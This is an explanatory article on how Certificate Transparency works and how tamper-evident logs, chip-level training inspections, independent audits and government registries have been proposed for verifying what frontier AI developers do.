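# Tamper-evident audit trails and registries for frontier AI, and what they borrow from Certificate Transparency

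## How Certificate Transparency works

Tamper-evident audit trails and registries for frontier AI are records of how companies build, test and release the most capable AI models, kept so that outsiders can check them. An audit trail is a dated record of steps and decisions that someone can later use to reconstruct what happened. It is tamper-evident if others can detect later changes to it, even though nothing prevents those changes. A registry is a database, usually kept by an authority, in which developers must enter their models, systems or evaluations. Researchers, standards writers, legislators and AI companies have proposed such schemes since 2020, but only some are in use. Some schemes copy Certificate Transparency (CT), the system of public logs that exposes wrongly issued website certificates, while others share only its aim.

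CT is older than these schemes and runs at web scale, so its history shows fairly well what a public log can do and where it fails. Its parts depend on one another, so a scheme that copies CT but leaves one out can lose most of the protection.

### Certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

When a browser opens a secure page, the site's server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The signature comes from a certificate authority, an organisation whose job is to check that whoever asks for the certificate controls the name. Browsers and operating systems carry a list of authorities they trust. If one of them signed the certificate, the browser accepts the key and uses it to set up an encrypted connection.

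The list is a weak point because any of the several hundred authorities on it can vouch for any name, as *Certificate Transparency*, a 2014 article by Laurie, one of CT's designers at Google, points out. Buying from a careful authority does little to protect the owner of example.com, because an attacker can get a false certificate for the site from a careless one. An attacker who has that certificate and can also get between a user and the site can pose as the site and read the traffic. The browser shows no warning, and the owner isn't alerted either, since the false certificate is never sent to them.

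This happened on a large scale in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority whose certificates browsers everywhere accepted. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report to the Dutch government, reconstructs the break-in day by day. An intruder entered the outer network on June 17, reached the segment with the certificate servers on July 1 and issued the first rogue certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the damage, but it had missed one that covered every Google subdomain. For weeks someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, until the certificate's contents appeared in public on August 28.

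The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not say whether there were more. DigiNotar had kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the files showed signs of tampering, so although a suspicious entry might be evidence of misuse, the lack of one could not rule it out. Some servers also held serial numbers that matched no certificate in the company's official records. Because no one could tell good certificates from bad, the only safe course was to stop trusting all of them, including the Dutch government's. According to Laurie, the revocation kept people in the Netherlands from buying and selling cars or clearing customs electronically. DigiNotar was bankrupt by September 20.

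On November 22, 2011, two Google engineers, Laurie and Langley, proposed in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for a certificate authority to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. This goal is more modest than preventing false certificates. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) turned the idea into a full specification, RFC 6962, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as an experimental protocol. According to the certificate authority DigiCert, Google began to require logging for one class of certificates in 2015 and for the rest in April 2018. In December 2021, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), or RFC 9162, formally replaced the first version. It kept the tree and the proofs but changed many of the formats around them.

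### Submission and the signed promise

An authority that wants to issue a certificate first creates a precertificate, which has the same contents as the certificate plus a mark that stops browsers from accepting it. The authority sends the precertificate to one or more logs. Anyone may submit a certificate, but a log accepts only those whose chain of signatures leads back to an authority it recognises. This keeps out spam and ties each entry to whoever is responsible for it. Under the 2013 rules, a wrongly issued precertificate counts as a wrongly issued certificate, so an authority cannot excuse itself by saying it never issued the final version.

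The log replies with a signed certificate timestamp. This receipt is only a promise to add the entry to the log's public tree within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. The authority normally includes the receipt in the certificate, signs the certificate and gives it to the customer.

The log returns a signed promise to add the entry because a signature takes less than a millisecond. The designers had first meant to return a full proof that the entry was in the log. But a reliable log runs on machines in several places, and these must agree on the order of entries before any proof can exist. During an outage that might take hours or even days, and Laurie reports that the certificate authorities would not accept such a delay in their business.

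The promise shifts the worry from an authority that does not publish to a log that, as Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet (2012) puts it, "promises to publish something, but doesn't". The second worry is easier to manage because anyone who holds the receipt can later demand proof that the entry is there, and if no proof comes, the receipt is evidence against the log. But until the delay runs out, a false certificate can be in use while no one outside can see it. The 2013 specification puts this window at one merge delay, which the 2021 version corrects to two because a log may also answer readers with a summary of its tree that is one delay old.

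### The Merkle tree and its proofs

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. CT's original hash function, SHA-256, turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. Change one letter of the input and the output changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A Merkle tree applies this function over and over. The log hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and so on upwards until a single value remains. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

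```
                   top
             /            \
        H1234              H5678
        /   \              /   \
     H12     H34        H56     H78
     / \     / \        / \     / \
   H1   H2 H3   H4    H5   H6 H7   H8
```

H6 is the hash of entry 6, H56 is the hash of H5 and H6 joined, and the top value depends on all eight entries. (In the specification, the log puts the byte 0x00 before an entry and 0x01 before a pair of hashes when hashing them, so that nobody can present a pair of hashes as an entry.) At intervals, the log adds its new entries, recomputes the top value, and signs it together with the number of entries and the time. The result, called a signed tree head, commits the log to every entry in the tree.

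Suppose a user wants to know whether a certificate is entry 6. The log need not send the other seven entries. It sends three hashes: H5, H78 and H1234. The user's software hashes the certificate to get H6 and then works upwards:

1. H5 joined with H6 gives H56.
2. H56 joined with H78 gives H5678.
3. H1234 joined with H5678 gives the top value.

These three hashes are the inclusion proof. If hashing the certificate with them in order produces the top value in the signed tree head, the certificate is in the log. To fake a proof for a missing certificate, the log would have to find other values that hash to the same top value, which the hash function makes infeasible.

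The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. Eight entries need three hashes because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A million entries need about 20, since multiplying 20 twos together gives a little over a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof takes up 640 bytes, while the million bottom-row hashes alone would take up 32 megabytes. *Right to History* (Jing Zhang, 2026) describes a log of AI agents' actions built on the same kind of tree and reports measured proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which is the expected 14 hashes.

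An inclusion proof covers only one version of the tree, so a log could include a certificate on Monday and drop it on Tuesday, and Tuesday's tree would still be well formed. A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains the earlier one unchanged. For example, if a log had six entries yesterday and has eight today, it sends the hashes H1234, H56 and H78. A reader who kept yesterday's tree head hashes H1234 and H56 together to recompute yesterday's top value. The reader then combines H56 and H78 into H5678, and combines H1234 with H5678 to recompute today's top value. If both results match the signed tree heads, the first six entries are the same in both trees. If the operator had altered entry 3 overnight, H34 and H1234 would also have changed, and no set of hashes would produce both top values. A consistency proof for a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

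### Browsers that refuse and monitors that read

Browsers pressure certificate authorities to use the logs. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires publicly trusted certificates to have enough signed timestamps from logs. Without them, a certificate fails to validate and the user does not reach the site. Certificates valid for up to 180 days need timestamps from two different logs, and longer-lived ones need three, in both cases from at least two operators. An attacker would rather keep a false certificate out of the logs, but it would then be nearly useless against Chrome's users. Logging it would let the owner of the affected domain see it.

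When a browser connects to a site, it checks only the signatures on the timestamps. It could also request an inclusion proof from the log, but that would reveal to the log which site the user was visiting. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency systems, notes that most browsers and similar software don't make this direct request for that reason. The user in effect trusts the promise that the certificate will be included in the log, and others check later whether it was.

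For years, Chrome enforced logging only by rejecting unlogged certificates, and an authority that issued one broke no Google rule. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) now requires authorities on Chrome's trusted list to log every precertificate before they issue the certificate itself. This requirement took effect on June 15, 2026. The policy still only recommends logging the final certificate.

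A CT log does not detect false certificates, so someone has to read its entries, a role CT calls a monitor. Under the specification, a monitor fetches the latest signed tree head, checks the signature, downloads all the new entries, and confirms that they produce the signed top value. It then searches the entries for the domain names it is watching. Domain owners have the strongest reason to do this or pay someone to do it, because an impostor would imitate them. Google also has a reason, since Chrome depends on the logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes an in-house monitor that tests whether logs are reachable, include the entries their operators promised, and stay consistent, with security engineers on rotation to respond to incidents.

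Even an owner with good reason to check the logs can miss unauthorized certificates, as Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) acknowledges. The internet company runs a widely used service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission, for internal tests by its own account. All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare missed them, even though it operates logs itself and runs a monitor that alerts customers to unauthorized certificates. Its system did not raise alerts for numerical addresses, its filtering could not handle the volume of its own certificates, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because there were too many. Two reports sent through its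 disclosure programme did not get through. Youfu Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, then described the certificates on a public mailing list on September 3, and Cloudflare acted the same day. It found no sign that anyone had abused them.

Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one" because Fina happened to log the certificates when it could have skipped the logs. Microsoft trusted Fina, but Chrome, Apple and Mozilla did not. Most of the software that looks up addresses does not require certificates to be logged, so Fina's would have worked just as well with that software unlogged.

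### Split views

The checks so far assume that everyone sees the same log. Suppose an attacker controls both an authority and a log, and issues a false certificate for example.com. The domain's real owner could see the certificate in an honest log, so the attacker keeps two trees. Entry 8 is the false certificate in the tree shown to the intended victims, and something harmless in the tree shown to everyone else. Both the victims and the owner can then check the log correctly without detecting the attack. A victim who asks for an inclusion proof gets a valid one, and the owner's monitor downloads all eight entries of its tree, recomputes the top value and finds that it matches.

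A different entry 8 produces a different H8, and therefore a different H78, H5678 and top value. The operator has had to sign two tree heads for the same log, both with eight entries but with different top values. Once a victim and a monitor compare them, they have proof of the fraud that the operator cannot deny, because both tree heads carry the log's signature. If the tree heads are of different sizes, the victim and monitor can ask for a consistency proof between them, but none exists. The operator also cannot quietly merge the two trees later, because anyone who has kept a tree head from the false branch would notice the break, so the operator has to keep each victim on that branch indefinitely.

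Getting clients to compare the tree heads they have seen is difficult. In 2013 Laurie and colleagues wrote that all clients should "gossip", meaning exchange these tree heads, but left the method to a later document. In 2014 Laurie suggested that browsers and servers might swap a few tree heads during ordinary web connections. In the second version, from 2021, Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can evade auditing by showing different views to different clients, and that users must therefore "treat each log as a trusted third party". They leave gossip undefined, as a matter for research. Hicks's 2023 survey found gossip still far from widespread. It describes witnesses as one substitute. These are independent parties, perhaps the operators of other logs, who check a tree head and jointly sign it, so that a targeted client can refuse a head without their signatures. The scheme can stall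 if there are too few witnesses.

In the meantime, users are protected mostly by the number of logs. Under Chrome's rule, an attacker needs a dishonest authority and also dishonest or hacked logs at two separate operators. This is much harder than corrupting logs at one operator, but it is a weaker assurance than the mathematics of the tree might suggest. Having several logs also protects against ordinary failures. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, explains that when Chrome first accepted logs of a newer design, it still required one timestamp from a log of the 2013 type, in case the untested software failed in several places at once.

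### The six features

Six features do the work in this design, and any proposal for AI records can be set against them.

1. **Append-only with proofs.** Inclusion and consistency proofs let an outsider establish what the log contains, and that nothing has vanished from it, without taking the operator's word. DigiNotar's own log files had nothing of the kind.
2. **Readable by anyone.** The specification forbids operators to impose any conditions on retrieving or sharing the data. The person who reported the 1.1.1.1 certificates needed nobody's permission.
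3. **A signed receipt before use.** The timestamp exists before the certificate does any work, and it binds the log to publish.
4. **Relying software refuses what is not logged.** This is where CT gets most of its completeness, the property that everything which should have been logged was logged. No proof about a tree can show that something is missing from it. The browser makes omission pointless.
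5. **Monitors with their own reason to look.** Domain owners read the logs to protect themselves, and need no order from a regulator.
6. **Several independent logs or witnesses.** They guard against split views, at present more by multiplying the parties an attacker must corrupt than by systematic comparison.

The first feature is software that anyone can copy. The fourth depends on a few browser makers with the power to shut an authority out of the market. Hicks doubts that this generalises, since the designers of most transparency systems have neither Google's influence nor its direct interest in keeping them running. Engineers have used the tree to log the encryption keys of messaging users and the modules of the Go programming language. AI companies use it for some of their server software, and standards writers are drafting a general version for signed statements of any kind.

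### Recorded is not the same as true

CT proves that an authority issued a certificate and that a log recorded it, but not that the authority was right to issue it. Laurie and colleagues write in the 2013 specification that a timestamp does not guarantee that a certificate was properly issued, because the domain's owner might not have checked the logs or the authority might have refused to revoke the certificate. The twelve wrongly issued certificates for 1.1.1.1 had valid signatures, were in the public record, and would have passed every check of the log's tree.

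This limit is tolerable in CT because the owner of example.com knows which certificates it ordered and can compare them with the log. For many other records, nobody can make such a comparison. Hicks gives the example of a company that logs its own salaries to show that it pays fairly. The log can work correctly even if the figures are invented, and nobody will find out unless employees can check their own entries. An AI developer's log of its own safety tests would have the same problem, unless someone outside the company had run or watched the tests.

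## Policy papers proposing audit trails for AI development

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the companies followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), written by 59 people from universities, think tanks and AI companies including OpenAI and Google, made ten recommendations to address this problem. The fifth concerns audit trails.

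"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) defines an audit trail as a log that lets someone trace the steps in a system's operation, and perhaps also in its design and testing. The log could begin when people decide what the system is for, continue through training, and end with the analysis of an accident. Developers can already produce much of the raw material, such as code changes, training logs and model outputs. At the time, there was no standard for which of these to keep or how to connect them.

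The precedent for the proposed audit trails is the flight data recorder, which captures several kinds of data every second and helps investigators reconstruct a crash. An AI audit trail would serve a similar purpose but would be easier to alter. A flight crew cannot rewrite the recorder's data, whereas an AI developer's trail consists of ordinary files on servers that its own staff run. After an accident, those staff may be the people with the most to hide.

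Brundage and colleagues recommend that standards bodies work with academia and industry on requirements for safety-critical uses of AI. They point to IEC 61508, a safety standard used in nuclear power and many other industries. Under a standard of this kind, an audit trail consists mostly of links from a safety requirement for the whole system to a requirement for its software, then to a design, then to the test that checked the design. An auditor can start at any requirement and look for evidence that it was met. Brundage and colleagues also ask that any AI version be free to read, since many standards are not.

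The recommendation mentions protection against rewriting only once, when it says that whoever chooses the trails must weigh "efficiency, completeness, tamperproofing, and other design considerations". A standards body could follow that advice and still choose a log that its owner can edit, whereas everything else in CT depends on the log being append-only. The recommendation requires none of CT's six features. The developer keeps the trail, auditors and regulators read it, and whether an alteration would be detectable depends on the developer's tools. The paper mentions one such tool, version control, for tracing individual documents. Git, the most common version-control system, chains its records together with hashes, but the owner of a Git archive can rewrite its history, and only someone who kept an older copy will notice.

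The 2020 paper's discussion of audit trails does mention one stronger design, suggesting that "proposed projects like Verifiable Data Audit" could give people confidence in logs of how data is used. The project came from DeepMind, and one of its two public authors was Ben Laurie, who had helped design CT and also signed the paper.

### DeepMind's ledger for patient data

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, had a health division that supplied hospitals with Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to signs of acute kidney injury. The division handled identifiable patient records, and its link to Google worried people. In July 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that London's Royal Free hospital trust had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind patient details to test the app.

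DeepMind intended the ledger to address such concerns, and announced it in March 2017 in *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017). Laurie was by then DeepMind's head of security and transparency, according to Digital Health News' *Google’s DeepMind building health data audit tool to counter transparency fears*. The ledger's design borrows directly from CT. DeepMind planned to build it on Trillian, open-source software whose append-only mode its developers describe as analogous to the original CT logs. Trillian implements ideas from *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015), which sought to extend the approach from certificates to other authorities that people have to trust, such as land registries.

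Each time DeepMind's systems used patient data, they would add an entry recording which data they had used and why, for example to run a blood test result through the National Health Service's algorithm for kidney injury. A Merkle tree would hold the entries, as in CT, so anyone who had kept an earlier top value could detect a change. Suleyman and Laurie saw no need for a blockchain, in which many strangers repeat calculations that take a lot of computing power to agree on a record, because hospitals and national health bodies could check the entries.

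The plan clearly has the first of CT's six features, an append-only log with proofs. It also has readers with their own reason to check the log, because the hospitals were legally in charge of the data. They could have searched the log in real time and set alarms for unusual uses. The public could not have read it, which is understandable given what the entries would reveal, although Suleyman and Laurie thought hospitals might later give patients or patient groups access. Hospitals and national bodies might have served as independent witnesses, but the announcement doesn't include details of how this would work.

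The plan had no equivalent of the browser that refuses an unlogged certificate, so software could have read a patient's record without writing an entry to the ledger. Suleyman and Laurie listed this problem first among their technical challenges, under the name "no blind spots", and wrote that "the concept falls apart" if data use can escape the ledger. They proposed combining mathematical proofs about the software with expert audits of the code and the data centre, and they were also interested in ways to guarantee the hardware. Although one of CT's inventors helped design it, the system still needed auditors to establish that the ledger was complete.

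It is not clear that any part of DeepMind Health's audit system ever ran in a hospital. DeepMind Health (2017) promised to take the first steps later that year, starting with a log of every access to stored patient data by people and machines. A year later, King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the division was "continuing to build" the system. DeepMind described itself as still "developing the foundations" in the annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), a group of outsiders it had invited to scrutinise its work. Third parties would "eventually" be able to audit the logs.

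In November 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would move to Google. Research Professional News reported that the review panel would close as a result. Google dropped the app in 2021 (MobiHealthNews, *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*). King's remark of June 2018 seems to be the last public statement about the ledger.

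*DeepMind Health*, by the design firm IF, records some of the surrounding design work that IF did for the division. IF sketched logs that would let patients and auditors see who had used a record, but these were fictional prototypes with no patient data. The prototype that went into production was a device that let clinicians log in with their identity cards. IF found that a complete log overwhelmed patients, so it designed a version that showed details only on request. Most readers of CT logs are programs that search for a known domain name, but a patient has no comparably simple way to tell whether an entry is wrong.

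When Brundage and colleagues cited the project in 2020, it was still a plan and had already lost its team, so their word "proposed" was accurate.

### Hashing the weights during training

In *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (2021), Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues proposed that independent auditors examine highly automated systems for prior risk assessment, an audit trail of the system's operation, and adherence to the rules of each jurisdiction.

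An audit of this kind depends a good deal on the company's cooperation. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) assumes much less cooperation. He supposes that the company or government training a model may want to break an agreed rule, but only if it can still appear to comply, and that it may employ hackers as good as any state's. The rule might be a limit on total computing power, a ban on certain training data, or a requirement to report large runs. An inspector, perhaps from a regulator or a rival country, needs evidence that no large training run broke the rule.

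Shavit's evidence comes from the chips. A model in training consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training keeps adjusting. They don't fit into one chip's memory, so each chip holds some of them. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, would briefly halt the work, copy that chip's weights to the developer's own storage, and compute a hash of the copy. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just before each snapshot.

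The hash reveals nothing about the model to the inspector, but it works as a commitment because only the original weights will match it if the inspector later asks for them. Shavit describes two places to keep the hash. The chip can store it in memory that only the firmware can write to, which suits data centres cut off from outside networks. Or the chip can sign the hash, send it to a server that the inspector trusts, and wait for the server's acknowledgement before resuming work. The second option comes close to CT's requirement for a signed receipt before a certificate is used. It also partly resembles a browser's refusal to accept a certificate without that receipt, since the chip can't continue training if it can't report.

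A hash of a model's weights doesn't show how the developer produced them. To make that checkable, the developer must keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, and give the inspector a hash of the transcript. The developer and inspector then check together, without exposing the developer's secrets, that training according to the transcript would have led to the weights in the snapshot. Repeating the run would take as much computation as the original, and it would probably not give exactly the same weights because of small differences between machines. Shavit treats this check as an open research problem. If developers could forge convincing transcripts, an inspector could conclude from the hashes only that the chips had trained some model.

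The developer also has the chips in its own building, and with unlimited physical access a skilled attacker can defeat a chip's protections. Shavit therefore relies on inspectors who visit the data centre or have chips brought to a neutral site. They check that the serial number is the one they asked for, read the stored hashes, and look for physical damage that would betray tampering. They needn't see every chip. If 1% of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examine one at random, they have a 99% chance of missing the run. With 300 chips the chance of missing it every time is

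0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The size of the stockpile hardly matters here as long as it is much larger than the sample: 300 inspections do about the same for 30,000 chips as for three million, if the guilty share is 1% in both.

Shavit's own formula gives a slightly lower chance of detection, because a chip used in the run may not have saved a snapshot during the period inspectors check. If a chip saves one every ten days on average and inspectors look back over 30 days, the chance that it has at least one is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. The share of chips that would reveal the run if inspected falls from 1% to 0.95%, and the chance of missing the run with 300 inspections rises to just under 6%.

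A run is hard to catch when it uses a small share of a large stockpile. Shavit calculates how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run, assuming that the owner uses Nvidia's H100 chips and spreads the run over a year. The first two rows show real models from OpenAI and Google, and the last two show projections.

| Training run | Chips used | Inspections a year if the owner has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
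|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |

The first entry is the 1% example, in which 10 of 1,000 chips were used in a violation. Down each column, the inspection work falls quickly as training runs get larger, so the method best suits the runs that governments would worry about most. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could monitor a future global stock of 10 million faster chips for runs the size of Chinchilla-280B. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

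The calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips to draw from. Inspectors can't select a chip that isn't on the list, so if all the chips used in a violation are missing, the chance of escape rises from 5% to 100%. Shavit proposes that governments track chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. CT gets certificates logged because Chrome makes an unlogged one nearly useless. Shavit's scheme relies instead on the risk that inspectors will catch an unlogged training run, and inspections can't start without a treaty or a law behind them.

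The scheme still has gaps. When Shavit wrote, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Until someone solves that problem, owners would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the chips they agreed to have monitored. Several companies might each contribute a small share of a forbidden run, so inspectors would have to sample from all the companies' chips as if they had one owner. And once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights and run it undetected on ordinary hardware.

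Like CT, the scheme has commitments and something like a receipt, but it has no public log, and only the inspector reads the hashes. Protected memory and physical examination replace CT's consistency proofs, and a single trusted server replaces its several logs. In the international version, rival governments would at least have a strong reason of their own to check. Shavit presents the scheme as a high-level design whose open problems others would have to solve, and the inspection numbers come from calculations rather than trials.

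### Auditors with deep access

Shavit's inspectors learn only about the training run. People also want to know whether an AI company's safety tests were any good, whether it can protect its models from theft, and who overruled whom before a release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts with access to the company's private information can settle such questions, which public records cannot. Miles Brundage, the lead author, also led the 2020 paper, whose first recommendation concerned third-party auditing.

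These papers argue that companies have good reason to keep model weights and the details of their security measures confidential, since a full public log of them would help thieves. Outsiders can rarely judge what companies do publish. Someone who reads that a model passed a safety test usually can't tell the exact test conditions, whether the result holds in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Judging this takes expertise as well as access. Financial auditors and product-testing laboratories already examine sensitive material under strict terms and publish conclusions that others can use.

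A second argument is that audits should cover the whole company, because risk also comes from models it uses only internally, its hardware and the way it makes decisions. Under this proposal, auditors would look inside the models, interview staff, and examine training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. In an interview, an auditor can ask an engineer about a worry that nobody wrote down, which even a well-protected log would not contain.

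There is some evidence from outside AI that publication is a poor substitute for audit. Hicks cites research by Ferry and Eckersley on English local authorities, which had to publish datasets after the government abolished formal audits. The data came with little context, and accountability weakened. Few citizens have the time or skill to work through such files. The same researchers found that publication can help where official auditors are corrupt, because it gives people a way around them. Auditors paid by the AI companies they audit pose a milder version of this problem. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

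The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice and is the paper's recommended baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, its near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's claims and assess the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their findings.

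This is a strong case against relying on public records alone, but a much weaker one against tamper-evident records, because an auditor with deep access still reads documents that the company wrote and stored. Governance records can show that a safety team approved a release on a certain day, but if the company could have rewritten them the week before the audit, they may show only what it wants the auditor to believe. DigiNotar's investigators had about as much access as they could want, but they could not rely on log files that the intruder had controlled. It's hard to see how anyone could reach level 4 without records that the company could not change.

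Hicks gives a reason to worry even when there is no intruder. Whoever runs a system knows about errors that outsiders may not, and can shape what is disclosed. Hicks's example is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which is linked to one of the country's worst miscarriages of justice. The people harmed by its faults had the strongest reason to prove them but the least access to the evidence.

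A company could make its records tamper-evident while keeping them confidential. It could publish a hash of each safety decision or test result on the day it is made, and show the document itself only to its auditor, months later. The public would learn nothing from the hash, but the auditor could use it to confirm that the document had not changed. This applies Shavit's arrangement to paperwork. The company could still write something false or leave a document out, but it would have to do so at the time, before it knew which facts would later matter, which is much harder than editing the file after an accident.

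Recording people's decisions has a drawback that recording chips does not. Hicks notes that people who know they are being watched may hide what they do, and their work can suffer. Staff who expect an auditor to read an unalterable copy of every safety discussion may speak frankly only off the record. Auditors would then have to use interviews to learn what the log had missed. So both logs and auditors are probably needed, with logs best suited to what machines record automatically and auditors to everything else.

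### General advice on tamper-evident logs

More recent papers routinely recommend tamper-evident records, mostly for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own and can hand work to one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if human-level ability first appeared in a large group of such agents rather than in one system. It proposes that agents do business in a controlled market with its own safety rules. It also recommends an append-only ledger of transactions and decisions, with entries "hashed and chained", so that when a chain of agents causes harm, overseers can trace it back to the decision that started it.

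They give few details of the design beyond that phrase. They say more about identity. Every agent would need a cryptographic identifier, listed in a central directory and tied to a legally responsible owner, to enter the market. A market that can turn away unidentified agents could also refuse transactions that are missing from the ledger, which would be the equivalent of Chrome's rule. The idea suits a market better than a company's internal records because the other party to a deal can demand proof that it was logged, but such a market would have to be created first.

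By 2026, guidance for companies that build or deploy agents often gave similar advice, telling them to record an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and, where possible, reasoning, to protect the log because it may hold private data, and to set alerts on it. Such a log helps a company investigate its own incidents, but even if it is described as "tamper-evident", an outsider still doesn't know who would notice tampering.

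In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing entry 40 changes the hash of every entry after it. If the operator holds the only copy, it can alter entry 40, recompute the rest in moments and present a chain that passes every check. The change is detectable only if someone else has kept a later hash from the original chain. Checking a single entry also takes an outsider more work with a chain than with a Merkle tree. In a log of a million entries, connecting the first one to the latest hash takes nearly a million steps, while a tree needs only a short inclusion proof.

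## Proposals for registries of models and evaluations

A company that holds the only copy of its log can rewrite it. A government registry could hold the records instead. The office that runs the registry would check the entries if it had the staff, and would decide who may see them.

People have to trust a registry to preserve old entries, which they can check for themselves in a transparency log. Suppose a developer files in January that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, then changes the entry in July after an incident. In a transparency log, the July statement would be a new entry, and anyone who had kept January's tree head could confirm that the old one was still there. A registry office might overwrite the January statement. A careful office would keep every version, but outsiders couldn't check that none was missing. In exchange, the office can correct mistakes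 and keep secrets. A log open to everyone can keep secrets only by recording hashes in place of contents.

### The Carnegie proposal

In July 2023, governments knew only what companies had chosen to tell them about the newest AI models. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that countries should begin by finding out who was training such models.

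Their rule would cover developers of large generative models above a threshold of size and capability, set near or slightly above GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that spring. Each developer would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model and data files. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry. A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive descriptions would face substantial penalties, at minimum removal from the registry.

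Removal from the registry would hurt a developer because Hadfield and colleagues also want to make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Customers would therefore have reason to ask for evidence of registration. Chrome similarly refuses certificates that have not been logged, but it checks every connection automatically, whereas a customer has to know the law, work out whether a model is above the threshold, and think there is some chance of being caught.

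Only the government would receive the filings. Hadfield and colleagues contrast this with the draft EU AI Act, which would have put details of such models in a public database. They think it is reasonable to protect some commercial details so that companies keep innovating, and they leave wider publication to future policy. This is slightly at odds with their argument that it is not democratically legitimate for companies alone to have this knowledge. A confidential registry would share it with only a few officials. That could help them enforce export controls or write better laws, but no outsider could tell if they were ignoring a worrying entry.

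Hadfield and colleagues also expect that most developers who register will mean no harm, and that those who avoid such a light duty will deserve a closer look from the police. The police can identify those who avoid it only if they have another way to find large models, since unregistered models won't be in the registry. Shavit's chip inspectors have the same difficulty with chips missing from their list.

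### What developers would file, and when

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a detailed design. Hadfield is one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. To keep the burden low, the registry would require no licence and no particular safety test, and developers would mostly report what they already know.

| Subject | What the developer files | What it can keep back |
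|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal name, registration number, emergency contact | |
| Openness | Licence, and whether users can get the weights, training data or code | |
| Size | Number of weights, to within 10%, and how many are active on average | |
| Training computation | Total operations, including later fine-tuning, to within 10% | |
| Training data | Amount, to within 5%, and types chosen from a list | Sources and copyright status |
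| Architecture | General design, number and kinds of layers | Exact configuration |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity, any cloud provider | Locations and detailed equipment lists |
| Security | Protections for weights, data and code | |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of the tests it has run | |
| Purpose | Main uses and major alternative uses, in plain language | |
| Monitoring | What it watches after release and what triggers a response | |

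McKernon and colleagues suggest that a model should qualify if it used at least 10^26 operations in training, was trained on at least 10^14 tokens (words or parts of words), or has at least 10^12 active weights. They suggest a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models that specialise in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or that demonstrably help people with them. They chose the numbers to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation.

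Fixed thresholds of this kind become outdated quickly. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight to nine months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations would take only about a sixth to an eighth as many two years later, so the new model would fall below the computation threshold while being just as dangerous. McKernon and colleagues accept that officials would have to keep revising the thresholds, and would prefer tests of dangerous abilities once those are reliable enough.

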